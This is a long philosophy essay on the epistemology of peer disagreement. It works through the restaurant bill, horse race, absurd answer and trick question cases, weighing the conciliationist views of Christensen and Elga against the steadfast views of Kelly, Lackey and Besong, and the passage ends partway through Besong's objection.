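# Extreme Disagreement Between Peers and Confidence in One's Own Reasoning

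## Why a peer's different answer usually counts against yours

The epistemology of disagreement is the study of how another person's opinion should affect your own. It concerns questions that have a right answer, such as whether it will rain tomorrow, rather than matters of taste. Much of the current debate goes back to papers from the 2000s, and most of it is about two people who have the same evidence, and no evident advantage over each other in judging it, but reach different conclusions. The problem also arises outside philosophy. For example, estimates of the chance that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction range from near zero to near 99 percent, and people at either end have to decide how much the estimates at the other end should affect their own.

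The standard example is a restaurant bill. *Epistemology of Disagreement*, by the philosopher David Christensen (2007), describes five people at dinner who agree to add a 20 percent tip and split the total evenly. You do the sum in your head and become highly confident that each person owes $43. A friend does the same and becomes just as confident that it's $45. You can both read the total clearly. You have done this together for years, and when you disagreed, she was right as often as you were. Neither of you is tired or has had more wine than the other. Christensen thinks you should now become less confident in $43 and more confident in $45, until you are about equally confident in each.

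Simple arithmetic supports him. Credence is degree of confidence in a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. Odds express it as a ratio, the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a credence of 0.99 is odds of 99 to 1. Suppose you each get such sums right 99 times in 100, and your mistakes are unrelated to hers. The chance that you are right and she is wrong is 0.99 × 0.01, or 0.0099. The chance that she is right and you are wrong is also 0.0099. The chance that you are both wrong is 0.0001. You will disagree on about two bills in a hundred, and on those bills your chance of being right is 0.0099 divided by 0.0199, just under one half. Your record justified odds of 99 to 1 before she gave her answer, but because her record is equally good, the disagreement leaves you at about even odds.

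That calculation treats your friend as an epistemic peer, someone you judge, before considering the disputed question, to be as likely as you to be right about it if you disagree. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018), Taylor knows as much as you do about the expert consensus on global warming and seems as likely as you to judge correctly whether it is happening. Yet if you learned that she denied it, you would put the chance that you were right at 95 percent, so she was not quite your peer in this sense. Your friend at the restaurant is, because the two of you have been right equally often in past disputes over the bill. In Taylor's case, you also judge her reliability after forming a view about the climate. Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007) places that judgement before you have thought the question through, so that your reasoning cannot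 colour your opinion of the other person.

Conciliationism is the view that learning of a peer's disagreement should usually move your credence markedly toward hers. The steadfast view is that you may often keep your credence when a peer disagrees. Conciliationists' favourite case is the bill, and Christensen observes in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* that even their opponents typically accept its verdict. Jennifer Lackey, who thinks conciliation is a mistake in some other cases, accepts it in this one. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly (2011) finds it obvious that if two equally reliable thermometers read 68 and 72 degrees, neither owner should go on believing his own. He grants that many people react the same way to a photo-finish horse race, but he rejects the general rule that others draw from such cases. In *More Hope for Conciliationism*,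 Justin (2025) sets out to defend that rule against one critic who has written its "obituary" and another who sees "no hope" for it.

Arithmetic alone settles what each person owes from the total, the tip and the number of diners. Philosophers call these facts first-order evidence because they bear on the share directly. Her answer still matters because it is higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how well someone has assessed the evidence. It bears on the share indirectly, through whether you did the sum properly. You already knew that you sometimes slip, and her different answer makes it more probable that you have slipped this time.

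In a 2005 paper, Kelly argued that higher-order evidence of this kind need not move a person who has reasoned correctly. If the numbers do come to $43, you have responded to them as you should and she has not, so she is the one who should revise. Christensen replies with a case in which 17 diners, all expert mental calculators, agree on $45. Kelly's argument would equally allow you to dismiss their answer, yet someone with ordinary arithmetic skills who stayed just as confident in $43 would be grossly irrational, even if $43 happened to be correct. Christensen also gives a case that involves no disagreement. A doctor has just worked out a dose when she learns that she earlier received a drug that makes 99 percent of those who take it bungle this sort of task. She may be in the other 1 percent, but she must still have the dose checked, because she cannot rationally be confident enough in it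 to give it to a patient. These cases seem decisive against the claim that being right is enough, and Kelly has since given up the 2005 argument, though he still holds that the first-order evidence should have some influence on what you end up believing.

### Independence and the two watches

A stubborn diner might use his own sum to judge his peer's, even though her answer is what called his sum into question. Each step of his reasoning looks fine to him: the answer is $43, so she is wrong, and a wrong answer is no reason to doubt his own.

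Conciliationists hold that you should assess a disagreeing person's reliability without relying on your own reasoning about the disputed question. They call this principle Independence, and it rules out dismissing a peer just because you think their answer is wrong. Christensen points out that without some such restriction, a layman could dismiss any number of people he himself regarded as experts, simply on the grounds that they had all got it wrong.

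Independence still allows you to discount people's opinions in many cases. If your friend has drunk most of the wine, you may discount her $45. If she is a child just learning arithmetic, you may discount it almost completely. Parents tend to overrate their children, so you may give little weight to a father's certainty that his daughter is the best violinist in her school. In each case, you can give your reason without first settling the question in dispute. Christensen designed the ordinary bill case to rule out such reasons.

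He tests the principle on a harder case, in which the evidence does not determine an answer. Two meteorologists with the same training and equally good records study the same data, and one arrives at a 55 percent chance of rain and the other at 45. If they had been asked beforehand who would be more likely to have made a mistake given those two forecasts, each should have said that neither would. Once the forecasts are in, the only change for the first forecaster is that she now has a line of reasoning she finds convincing. But she knew in advance that she would have one, and that her colleague would too, so she can hardly treat it as evidence about which of them is more reliable today.

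Christensen uses an example of two watches to argue that a belief deserves no priority just because it is yours. You and your friend both wear year-old Acmes with good records, but yours reads 4:10 and hers reads 4:20. The discrepancy gives you as much evidence that your watch is slow as that hers is fast, even though yours is the one on your wrist.

Critics reject the comparison between people and watches. In *Not Just a Truthometer*, Enoch (2010) argues that we cannot and should not treat ourselves as mere devices with a certain chance of registering the truth. Anyone who deliberates has to start from her own beliefs. As Justin reconstructs the argument, a diner who believes the answer is $43 takes that to be a fact and her friend's answer to be a denial of it, so she does not see two opinions of equal standing. She may therefore blame the dispute mainly on her friend's mistake and lower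 her trust in both of them, but more sharply in her friend. Justin objects that this counts the disagreement twice, once against the friend and once against oneself. The objection seems too quick, since one disagreement between two watches reduces trust in both. Enoch still needs a reason for lowering trust unevenly. You have to reason from your own beliefs, but they include the belief that your friend is as good at this as you are, which favors lowering your trust in both people equally.

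### Elga's horse races

Elga argues against giving your own answer more weight than a peer's. You and a friend watch a race between Horse A and Horse B, and beforehand you regard her as just as good a judge of finishes as you are. You become confident that A won, and she becomes equally confident that B did. Suppose it were reasonable for you to favour yourself modestly, with a credence of 0.7 that you are right. Disagreeing with her would then be enough to give you some evidence that you judged this race correctly and she misjudged it, and so some evidence that you are the better judge.

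A long series of races shows why this is odd. Suppose you compare your verdicts with hers but never learn the results, and in each dispute you are 70 percent confident that you are right. If you treat the races as independent, then after ten disputes you should be about 85 percent sure that you were right in more than half of them. After a hundred, you should be more than 99.99 percent sure. You would have become almost certain that your eyesight is better than hers without checking a single result. Elga calls this bootstrapping, a term he takes from an older argument about perception, in which someone "confirms" that his colour vision is reliable by looking at a red wall, seeing that it is red, and noting that his eyes were right again.

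Elga adds that the result is just as absurd if you really are the better judge. You may have called most of the races correctly, but comparing your verdicts with hers gives you no evidence that you did. This also makes the argument awkward for anyone who thinks the person with the right answer can stand firm. The argument's weakness is that it depends on our finding the result absurd. Enoch could accept trusting the friend's judgment a little less after each dispute, on the ground that a person who reasons from her own beliefs can do nothing else. But that is a lot to accept over a hundred unchecked races.

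Elga concludes that you should not favour yourself without some prior reason. On his version of conciliationism, the equal weight view, your credence that you are right should equal your prior credence that you would be right in a disagreement of this kind, given the circumstances. For example, if you knew that your friend cannot think straight in great heat, you might have been 80 percent confident beforehand that she would be the one in error if you disagreed on a very hot day. If you then disagree on such a day, you should be 80 percent confident that she is wrong. The view therefore puts you at even odds only when you expected even odds with that person in those conditions.

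### Conciliating without averaging

Christensen uses a medical example to argue that you should move all the way to even odds with a peer, rather than make a smaller concession. Suppose you and another doctor study the same patient. You give diagnosis A a credence of 0.65 and diagnosis B 0.35, while she gives A 0.35 and B 0.65. If long experience has shown her to be very slightly more reliable than you, you should treat the patient for B, as you would surely want if you were the patient. Your credences should therefore end up closer to hers than to your original ones. If a slight difference in reliability takes you past the midpoint, it is hard to see why you should stop short of it when the two of you are equally reliable.

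Cases like this one lead people to think of conciliation as averaging. On Kelly's description of the equal weight view, if an agnostic gives the existence of God a credence of 0.5 and an atheist gives it 0.1, each should move to 0.3. But averaging credences does not mean averaging answers, and the restaurant case gives no reason to believe that the share is $44.

But even averaging credences fails as a general rule. Christensen supposes that the considerations incline you to a credence slightly above 0.92 in some claim, but you settle on 0.92 because you know you make mistakes. Then you learn that a peer, who seems to have reasoned in much the same way, has reached 0.91. Averaging would lower your credence to 0.915. But her close agreement is a reason to think you did not make a mistake, so you should both raise your credences above 0.92.

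Odds show how large the effect could be. A credence of 0.92 is odds of 11.5 to 1, and 0.91 is about 10 to 1. If the claim began at even odds and the two of you had examined entirely separate evidence, you could multiply these odds to get about 116 to 1, a credence above 0.99. People who share evidence will also share some errors, so your confidence should rise by less, though the example doesn't give enough detail to say how much less. Jehle and Fitelson (2009), in *What Is the “Equal Weight View”?*, examine how difficult it is to turn "equal weight" into an exact rule of probability. Even without an exact rule, a peer's thinking serves as a check on yours, so your confidence should fall when the peer disagrees and rise when the peer agrees.

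Suppose instead that your friend had announced $450, more than the whole bill. Hardly anyone thinks you should move to even odds between $43 and $450. Christensen and Elga both agree that you may keep your answer, but it is less clear that they are entitled to say so. Your confidence in $43 cannot explain this on its own, since even a 99 percent record did not let you keep that confidence when your friend said $45. The natural reason, that the share can't be $450, looks much like the stubborn diner's reasoning, which Independence rules out. A conciliationist needs some ground for dismissing the absurd answer that does not come from her own reasoning about the bill. If there is none, Independence fails in the same restaurant case that made it seem most plausible.

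## A share larger than the whole bill

Christensen raises the $450 case as an apparent counterexample to his own account. If five people owe $43 each, the whole bill comes to about $215 with the tip, so your friend's answer of $450 each is more than twice what the table owes. He would have you adjust your confidence only slightly, for the remote possibility that someone quietly ordered an extravagant bottle of wine and you also misread the total. Yet he admits that you would naturally dismiss her answer for exactly the same reason you believe it is false.

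The ordinary case showed that great confidence can't be the whole explanation, and Christensen also describes a case about a lottery ticket in which even far greater confidence should give way. The distance between the two answers alone can't show which of you slipped either, because a slip that turned a true share of $450 into $43 would have to be just as wild as one that turned $43 into $450.

### The check your friend seems to have skipped

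Christensen's explanation starts from how each of you reached your opinion. Besides doing the sum, you know that one person's share can't be larger than the whole bill. He compares this to the common-sense check that middle-school students learn to use to catch their own mistakes, and he thinks it is much less prone to error than mental arithmetic. You have no reason to think your friend made the check, and some reason to think she didn't. So your opinion that the share isn't $450 rests on very reliable reasoning, while her opinion that it is $450 probably rests on mental arithmetic alone. A mistake on her part therefore explains the disagreement better than one on yours.

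He adds an observation, which he credits to Adam Wager, to show that you are not just favouring yourself. If you had come up with $450 in your own head and then compared it with the total, you would have rejected it at once. You reject your friend's answer because you trust that comparison over mental arithmetic, no matter who did the arithmetic.

Suppose, for illustration, that mental arithmetic goes wrong once in 100 times and the check once in 10,000, and that these failures are unrelated. A single slip is enough to make your friend wrong that the share is $450, but you are wrong to deny it only if your sum and your check both failed, which happens once in a million times. Her mistake is then about 10,000 times as likely as yours. If she says $45 instead, the check doesn't help, because $43 and $45 both pass it. One slip by either of you would explain the disagreement, so the two of you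 are again equally likely to be wrong.

You would also be back at even odds over $450 if she had made the check too, since her answer would then have needed two failures as well. So it matters a great deal whether she skipped it. The obvious evidence that she did is her answer of $450, which the check would have caught, but this argument relies on the result of your own check and comes uncomfortably close to the stubborn diner's reasoning.

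Christensen offers a better argument. Two people who apply a highly reliable method to the same evidence will seldom reach different opinions. If your opinion rests on such a method and someone disagrees, the disagreement is itself evidence that she didn't use it. On the numbers above, two people who had both made the check would disagree on about two bills in a million. If only one of them had made it, they would disagree on about one in a hundred, which is 5,000 times as often. Even if your friend normally makes the check 99 times in 100, the odds are now about 50 to 1 that she skipped it tonight.

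This calculation uses the fact that you reached a verdict on the dispute by checking, but it doesn't assume that the verdict was right. It also depends on personal information, meaning what you know about your own state but can't know as well about hers. You remember comparing $450 with the total, but you can only estimate how often she makes such comparisons.

All of this concerns whether the share is $450, the question Christensen asks his readers to concentrate on. Whether you should stay just as confident in $43 is a slightly different question. If her slip is no evidence about your own sum, you should be as confident in $43 as you were before she spoke. But $450 is ten times $45. If she most likely put the decimal point in the wrong place, then her arithmetic probably gave $45, and the two of you are having the ordinary disagreement between $43 and $45, even though you can dismiss $450.

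### Facts about your reasoning

Christensen says that your grounds for discounting your friend's answer are considerations about your reasoning, not the reasoning itself. When she says $450, you might think, "A share can't be more than the bill, so she's wrong." Or you might think, "I reached my opinion by a kind of reasoning that hardly ever fails, and she probably didn't, so she's probably wrong." The first thought uses the result of your check as a premise. Someone who had never seen the bill could reach the second conclusion, knowing only how the two of you had worked out your answers.

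In his later reply to critics, Christensen turns this into something like a test. He discusses a diner who has confirmed his sum many times with pencil and calculator, and points out that the diner could have formulated his argument for distrusting a friend who disagrees before doing the sum, or even before seeing the bill. The argument can't take the diner's answer for granted, because he could have made it before he had an answer.

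What people say in these situations is a poor guide to what justifies their beliefs. When you correct a child who is learning arithmetic, you might say that the answer is $43, so she has it wrong. Your justification is what you already knew about children's arithmetic, even though you sound like the stubborn diner. Christensen thinks the same is true of "it's more than the whole bill", which is a natural remark but doesn't describe why you should think the other diner made the error.

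Christensen, in *Formulating Independence*, illustrates the distinction with a deliberately artificial example. A reliable source tells Alicia that Karla has a May birthday if and only if Kayla doesn't, and that either Kayla has a May birthday or the twins Layla and Lola both do. Alicia infers, with 99 percent confidence, that Karla doesn't have a May birthday unless Layla does. Then she learns that someone has slipped her a drug that distorts complex reasoning about birthdays. When people on the drug become highly confident of such a conclusion, they are wrong 30 percent of the time, and her own record with it is no better. She should lower her confidence to about 70 percent.

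Her reasoning happens to be valid. But she can't argue that the drug hasn't affected her today because her premises are true and her conclusion follows from them. That would rely on the same reasoning the drug may have impaired. She can, however, use facts about that reasoning. If she knew that the drug had no effect on reasoning about people whose names begin with K or L, she could raise her confidence again, because all four names begin with one of those letters.

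He also gives a restaurant example in which you know that your friend is particularly bad at sums when the total has 7s in it, and tonight's total has three. You may therefore lose less confidence than usual when she disagrees with you. The figures on the bill determine the right answer, but they are also evidence of how likely she is to have found it, so Independence can't simply require you to set them aside. Under his revised formulation, you set aside only their direct bearing on the answer. You then ask how confident someone should be in your answer, given that you reached it from those figures with a certain confidence, and given everything you know about your own reliability.

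The stubborn diner can't exploit this distinction by saying that, as a matter of fact about their reasoning, he reached $43 by correct arithmetic and his friend reached $45 by incorrect arithmetic. He can only know that his arithmetic was correct by doing it again and trusting the result. They both used mental arithmetic, so that fact doesn't favor him either. He needs a fact that favors him and that he could establish without settling what the share is, and the ordinary bill case has none. When her answer is $450, there is at least one, which is that his opinion has passed through a much more reliable kind of reasoning than hers seems to have.

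### An answer that strikes you as insane

In Elga's version of the story, which uses smaller numbers, you and your friend divide the bill for a modest dinner, and your answer is $28 while hers is $280. This seems to be a problem for the equal weight view, because she is your peer and yet you should obviously favour your own answer.

Elga replies that your reaction to her answer is one of the circumstances of the disagreement, just as the heat was for the friend who can't think straight on hot days. You find her answer insane, and you are much more confident that $280 is wrong than that $28 is right. Before doing the sum, you would have said that if the two of you disagreed, neither was more likely to be right. But if you had been asked about a disagreement in which you found her answer utterly insane, it would have been natural to say that you were more likely to be right. When such a disagreement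 occurs, the equal weight view tells you to favour your answer by as much as you would have predicted. Elga treats a weather forecaster similarly. You follow her when she is confident of snow, but if she is confident that it will rain eggplants, you conclude that she has gone crazy.

Someone can be your peer in general but not in the dispute you are having now. Suppose you and your friend have settled a hundred past disputes with a calculator. Ninety were ordinary, and each of you was right in 45. In another five, you thought her answer was insane while she thought yours was merely mistaken, and you were right every time. In the last five, those reactions were reversed, and she was right every time. Each of you has been right 50 times, so you are exact peers overall. But if her answer tonight strikes you as insane and yours strikes her as merely mistaken, the five past disputes in which you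 both reacted that way are a better guide than the full hundred.

Elga has to limit what counts as a circumstance. He includes how much scratch paper each of you had, how much coffee you had drunk, how confident you felt, how absurd each of you finds the other's answer, and whether the sum involved carrying many 1s, which would matter if your friend often forgets to carry them. He excludes the detailed steps that led you to your answer. If you included those steps, you couldn't say how likely you were to be right without working through the problem, so your opinion would no longer be prior to your reasoning about it. The view would also become trivial, because it would say only that you should update on everything you have learned, which those who favour giving their own judgment extra weight could also accept. Finding an answer insane still counts as a circumstance, because you could have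 that reaction whether or not the answer was correct.

But how much weight such a reaction deserves depends on how often similar reactions have been right. Someone who finds half of his friends' answers insane, and is usually wrong about it, has no reason to expect to be right the next time. Elga says it is "natural to assume" that you are more likely to be right when you find an answer insane. That is a natural assumption for restaurant bills because, as Christensen explains, a share that strikes you as insane has usually failed a quick comparison with the total or with what dinners cost, and those comparisons are very reliable. The two accounts are compatible here, and Elga describes his reply as a generalization of Christensen's. If your sense of absurdity came from somewhere else, such as never having heard anyone defend the answer, you would need separate evidence that such reactions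 tend to be right.

Elga's version has an advantage when you can't say what your reaction is based on. An experienced bookkeeper may glance at a column of figures and feel at once that the total is impossible, without being able to say why. To apply Christensen's explanation, she would first have to identify, at least roughly, the kind of reasoning involved. She can apply Elga's using only her track record, and if such feelings have nearly always proved right, she may rely on this one too.

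### When she finds your answer equally insane

So far you have known how her answer seems to you, but not how yours seems to her. Elga points out that his explanation depends on this asymmetry, and he then removes it. Suppose your friend tells you that your $28 is utterly insane and obviously out of the ballpark, which is exactly what you think of her answer.

This alone doesn't put you at even odds. Elga says the bare description doesn't settle what you should have expected beforehand in such a dispute, so he adds a history. The two of you have often found each other's answers insane, and when you settled these disputes, each of you had to admit defeat about half the time. Given that history, on the equal weight view you should think she is as likely as you are to be right about tonight's bill. Elga finds this verdict plausible in its own right.

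Suppose you have had this kind of dispute twenty times, and in ten of them the figure you thought ridiculous proved correct. Then even odds seem right, although $280 each for a modest dinner still looks ridiculous, because your sense of the ridiculous does no better than a coin toss in these disputes. Something must have gone wrong on those ten evenings that you couldn't detect, such as misreading the total, and you have no reason to think it hasn't happened again. The strange part of the case is the history, which hardly anyone has with a friend over restaurant bills.

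Without the history, the two explanations can point you toward different evidence. Your friend's incredulity matches yours, but it doesn't show that she compared her answer with the total. If you saw that she never looked at the total again after starting her sum, Christensen's explanation still supports your answer, however loudly she scoffs at $28. Elga can agree, because he can count what you saw as a further circumstance. So the fact that she finds your answer insane too isn't enough by itself to justify even odds. You also need a reason to think that her reaction is about as good a sign of error as yours. Either a record of past disputes or an equally reliable check could provide one.

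### Kelly's simpler explanation

Kelly offers a much shorter explanation of the $450 case and doesn't examine the other two. You know the total, and it is less than $450. Given everything you know, it would be completely unreasonable to give any significant credence to a share of $450, even though a peer believes it, because the facts about the bill far outweigh the fact about her opinion. Kelly is applying what he calls the Total Evidence View, on which the right response to a disagreement depends on both the original evidence and the evidence that people's opinions provide. How much the opinions count can range from nearly everything to, as in this case, nearly nothing.

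He also thinks the case is at least a "prima facie embarrassment" for the equal weight view. You could have arbitrarily strong evidence that someone is your peer, and she could still give a patently absurd answer one evening. It would not be credible that you then had to give her answer the same weight as yours. The hundred disputes above suggest a reply. Evidence that she is your peer is evidence about how often each of you is right across all your disagreements. However strong it is, it doesn't show that you are equally likely to be right when one answer is absurd.

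Kelly's explanation is appealing because it matches what diners actually say, but it has trouble explaining why the ordinary case is different. The total, the tip and the number of diners entail your answer, so they rule out $45 as conclusively as they rule out $450. If these facts can outweigh your friend's opinion when she says $450, they should also outweigh it when she says $45. The difference between the cases must therefore lie in how well you can tell what the facts support. You can see at a glance that $450 is too much, but you have to do a sum to rule out $45, and you sometimes get sums wrong. Christensen's explanation relies on this difference in reliability.

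Kelly argues that when you believe something because you recognize that your evidence supports it, you are justified in thinking that your evidence supports it, since you couldn't recognize this without being justified in thinking it. Someone who misjudges the same evidence hasn't recognized what it supports. A defender of the equal weight view therefore has to say that a person who correctly sees what the evidence shows is no better justified in her assessment of it than a person who gets it wrong, and Kelly finds this dubious.

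He also denies that recognizing what your evidence supports always requires further, independent evidence. For example, you can recognize that all the evidence you now have supports the belief that the sun is larger than the moon, and there is no additional evidence for you to rely on. In such cases, he says, the original evidence supports both the belief and the claim that the belief is reasonable.

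The argument about the sun and the moon is a good one, but it concerns what you can recognize before anyone disagrees with you. Suppose you got $43 by correct arithmetic. Then you too recognized what the numbers support, and your friend, who got $45, didn't. If that recognition were enough to justify favoring your own answer, you could stay well above even odds in the ordinary bill case, and most opponents of conciliationism agree that you can't. Kelly can reply that your friend's answer undermines your recognition when it is $45 but not when it is $450. He would still have to explain the difference, and it's hard to see what could explain it except that comparing two numbers is much more reliable than mental arithmetic.

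Suppose the bill reads $179 before the tip, and you then learn that you misread the total in half of your past disputes over absurd answers. You should no longer dismiss $450 so easily, although the figures you see haven't changed. Kelly can accept this, because he also counts evidence about your reliability as part of your total evidence. But then the facts about the bill outweighed her opinion only because you had good reason to trust your reading of them.

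### Whether Independence throws evidence away

Kelly's explanation reflects his more general objection to conciliationism, that it makes people's opinions count for everything and the original evidence for nothing. Christensen adapts two of Kelly's cases. In one, the evidence supports a credence of 0.2 in some claim. A thinker called Right gives it 0.2, and her peer Wrong gives it 0.8. On a simple version of the equal weight view, both should move to 0.5. Kelly finds it implausible that they must make equally large revisions when only one of them made a mistake. In the other case, the evidence again supports 0.2, but Wrong gives the claim 0.7 and Wronger gives it 0.9, so they split the difference at 0.8. Kelly doubts that two people can acquire a rational belief just by averaging two bad ones.

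Christensen agrees that they can't, but denies that conciliationism implies otherwise. Conciliationism is a view about how to respond to one piece of evidence, the other person's disagreement. Someone who responds correctly to the disagreement but mishandles the rest of the evidence will still have an irrational belief. Right and Wrong also aren't equally rational, even though both end up with a credence of 0.5. Right assessed the original evidence correctly, and she was not at fault for then taking account of further evidence that happened to be misleading. Wrong still has a reason to lower his credence that he has never taken into account.

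Kelly raised a puzzle about this in conversation with Christensen. Right and Wrong end up with the same evidence and the same credence, so how can one be more rational than the other? Christensen answers that some evidence bears differently on different people. He imagines taking part in a trial in which he has a 50 percent chance of having swallowed a pill that ruins algebraic reasoning. He has to take this into account when he works on an algebra problem, but anyone else working on the same problem can ignore it. Similarly, Right can use Wrong's opinion to check her reasoning, but she can't use her own opinion to check itself. An outsider who looked at the evidence and both opinions would have Right's judgment as support and Wrong's as opposition, and should end up with a credence somewhere below 0.5. Kelly thinks Right should have that credence too, while Christensen thinks it is correct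 for the outsider but not for Right.

This answers the charge that Independence throws evidence away. In the restaurant, the total on the bill is still part of what makes it reasonable for you to reject $450. Independence only prevents you from also treating your friend as unreliable solely because the total proves her wrong. The reply is less convincing as an argument that Right should go all the way to 0.5. Someone who shares Kelly's sense that good reasoning deserves some credit, even when the reasoner can't prove that it was good, will find that step as hard to accept as before. The $450 case can't settle this, because Kelly and the conciliationists agree about what you should believe in it. The common-sense check does answer the objection that Independence gives the wrong verdict in that case.

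### Trick questions

In 2012, Arsenault and Irving proposed a family of counterexamples to Independence in which the peer's answer is tempting rather than absurd. While working through a question, you almost fall for a trick that is easy to miss, but you catch it in time. A peer then gives the answer you nearly gave. Arsenault and Irving argue that you may use the step where you caught the trick as evidence that someone of your general competence probably fell for it.

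Suppose a restaurant adds a 20 percent service charge to a $100 bill, then takes 20 percent off the new total because you have a voucher. How much do you pay? You almost say $100, since the two changes seem to cancel out. Then you notice that the discount applies to $120, so you save $24 and pay $96. Your friend, who is as good at this as you are, says $100. It seems reasonable to think she made the mistake you almost made.

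$100 is a sensible amount to pay, so no common-sense check rules it out. You can explain her error because her answer is so inviting. But your explanation appears to depend on your own reasoning about the question. You think she fell for a trick because you think $100 is wrong, and you think that because of the step that took you to $96. Arsenault and Irving let you dismiss a peer whose conclusion you disagree with only if your reasoning is part of the right sort of explanation of why she finds a false conclusion plausible. In the ordinary bill case, you have no such explanation and can only suppose that she slipped somewhere.

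Christensen cites their paper when he separates facts about a person's reasoning from its cogency, and a conciliationist can use that distinction to respond. You first leaned toward $100, then looked again and changed your answer to $96, and your friend answered $100. These facts hold whichever answer is correct. You could also have said in advance that when one person gives an answer that the other has considered and then rejected, the one who rejected it is more often right. If so, you can favour your answer without assuming that $96 is correct.

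Christensen handles a similar counterexample, due to Andrew Moon, in the same way. Boris has a reliable acquaintance, Cho, who tells him that Peggy is at the party and that if she is there, Quinn is unreliable about her whereabouts. Quinn, whom Boris hardly knows, says that Peggy isn't there. Boris dismisses him, and seems to rely on the very belief that Quinn denies. But Boris can describe his situation in general terms. A source he knows to be reliable has made a claim and warned him that, if it is true, a second source is unreliable about it. The second source, about whom he knows nothing else, denies the claim. In situations like that, the claim is very likely to be true, and Boris can see this without assuming that Peggy is at the party.

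The reply works less well for trick questions. Saying that you caught a trick assumes that your second answer is better than your first. In neutral terms, you only changed your mind, and people sometimes talk themselves out of a correct answer by seeing a trick that isn't there. If second thoughts have been right in 80 percent of such disputes, Independence lets you be at most 80 percent confident in $96. Arsenault and Irving would let you disregard your friend's answer. You can add other neutral facts, such as that questions about successive percentages often catch people out, and these may raise that limit a good deal. But you can't add that the discount really does come to $24, which is what makes you feel so sure.

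Whether this is a defect depends on how you should treat a friend who has her own explanation of the disagreement. Suppose she says she was about to answer $96, but then decided that adding 20 percent and taking off 20 percent must leave you where you started. She now thinks that you fell for a trick and that she caught it. If you may rely on the step that convinced you, it's hard to see why she may not rely on hers, except that yours is correct. If you insist on that exception, you return to Kelly's old view that the person who has in fact reasoned well can stand firm. It seems right that you should both be less sure, as Independence requires, until you have gone through the sum together, which would take about ten seconds.

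So the trick questions are a counterexample to Independence if it requires you to set aside everything about how you reached your answer, but not to Christensen's revised form, which lets you use the fact that you changed your mind as long as you don't assume you were right to change it. A conciliationist who adopts this form has to accept that a person who has seen through a trick should sometimes be less confident than she feels, at least until she has explained the trick to her friend.

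## A colleague who denies that 2 + 2 = 4

You can reject a share of $450 by comparing it with the total, but some absurd answers don't fail any separate check. If a colleague denied that 2 + 2 = 4, you would have nothing more reliable than your own grasp of the sum to test his answer against, yet you wouldn't lower your confidence to 50%.

Lackey (2008), in *A justificationist view of disagreement's epistemic significance*, gives an account of disagreement that covers such cases. She argues that how far a disagreement should move you depends on how much justified confidence you had in your belief, meaning confidence supported by your evidence, and on what you know about your own epistemic situation. She therefore rejects both the view that you can always keep a belief that a peer denies and the view that you never can. She developed the account in two papers published in 2010.

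The colleague who denies that 2 + 2 = 4 is the starkest of Lackey's cases. Barker's *Disagreement and Deep Disagreement* retells another, in which Lackey is having lunch in the apartment she shares with Edwin and Estelle. She asks Edwin to pass the wine to Estelle, and he replies that Estelle isn't there today. Until then Lackey had no reason to suspect that anything was wrong with his eyes or his mind, and he doesn't seem insincere. In another of her cases, Lackey and her neighbour Jack have lived in the same Chicago building for fifteen years, and both often eat at a restaurant called My Thai. When she mentions that she is on her way to My Thai on Michigan Avenue, he tells her it's on State Street.

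Lackey thinks she may keep her belief in each case, as confidently as before. In Edwin's case, she argues that one of them must be wrong about whether Estelle is at the table, and that people almost never make that mistake unless something is seriously wrong with them. Lackey knows that she hasn't been drinking or taking drugs, that she has her contact lenses in, and that she has no history of hallucinations. She knows much less about Edwin. She concludes that the most likely explanation is that something is wrong with him or that he lacks some relevant information; in her words, he is "not well, either evidentially or cognitively".

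Lackey's personal information, combined with her high justified confidence, acts as a symmetry-breaker. A defeater is a reason that takes away a belief's justification. Edwin's denial gives Lackey a defeater for her belief that Estelle is present, but her personal information lets her defeat that defeater. She could still lose her justification if she learned something new, such as that someone had drugged her wine.

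Lackey's account doesn't require certainty. Besong notes in *Disagreeing with Confidence* that Lackey counts ordinary beliefs as confident enough, such as a belief about where a favourite restaurant is. The two people also don't have to be exact equals. Lackey thinks people who matched in everything even remotely relevant would be "epistemic clones" rather than peers.

### Why you need both confidence and personal information

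Edwin may be just as confident that Estelle isn't there as Lackey is that she is. Lackey says that without a symmetry-breaker, her refusal to revise would be little more than "dogmatic egotism". Suppose you knew Edwin's condition as well as your own, including how he slept, what he drank and whether he means what he says. You could still infer from your confidence that mistakes about who is at the table are extremely rare. But one of you has just made one, and you can't infer who it was from how rare such mistakes are.

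Personal information isn't enough by itself either. When you get $43 and your friend gets $45, you know that you are sober and sincere, and you know less about her, but Lackey agrees that you should still conciliate. Barker explains why Lackey's argument doesn't work in this case. You may have got the sum wrong because you rushed, were slightly more tired than you thought, or drank half a glass of wine too much. You can tell that you aren't drunk, but you can't detect such small effects from the inside. They were a real possibility before anyone disagreed with you, so you never had the very high justified confidence that Lackey's argument requires.

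Even high confidence and personal information together may not be enough. Barker imagines that Lackey's belief about My Thai came from Google Maps instead of years of eating there. She might be extremely confident in it and perfectly sober, but her sobriety would be no evidence that the map was right. Personal information has to bear on the ways your belief is likely to be wrong. If you have walked to a restaurant a hundred times, you are unlikely to be wrong about its street unless your memory is failing, and you have some evidence about whether it is.

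### The thief's twin

Besong thinks Lackey's account makes it far too easy to stand firm. He uses "conviction" for a belief in which you have very high justified confidence. As he reads her, you need not revise a conviction when a peer disagrees, as long as you know more about your own mental condition than about your peer's. But you nearly always do, and Lackey herself says that she rarely, if ever, knows as well as in her own case whether an opponent is distracted, melancholy or short of sleep. On this reading, you would almost never have to revise a conviction because a peer disagreed.

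He adapts a well-known example to show how dogmatic that would be. Keith sees a man hide a library book under his coat and recognizes him as Tom Grabit, who has often attended his classes. He calls out Tom's name, and the thief runs away. Keith's colleague Terence, who also teaches Tom, says that Tom wasn't in the library, because Tom had told him he would be at a conference thousands of miles away. Terence has also heard that Tom has an identical twin, John, who may well have been in the library. Before Terence spoke, Keith had every reason to be sure that he had seen Tom, and he knows more about his own condition than about Terence's. If convictions are immune, Keith may stay just as sure even after hearing about the twin.

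Lackey might reply that Terence isn't Keith's peer, since Terence knew about the twin and Keith didn't. Besong answers that Keith also knew something Terence didn't, because he saw the thief, and that Lackey's notion of a peer allows for such differences. Each man's evidence can also explain away the other's. Keith may have seen the twin, or Tom may have invented both the conference and the twin before stealing the book.

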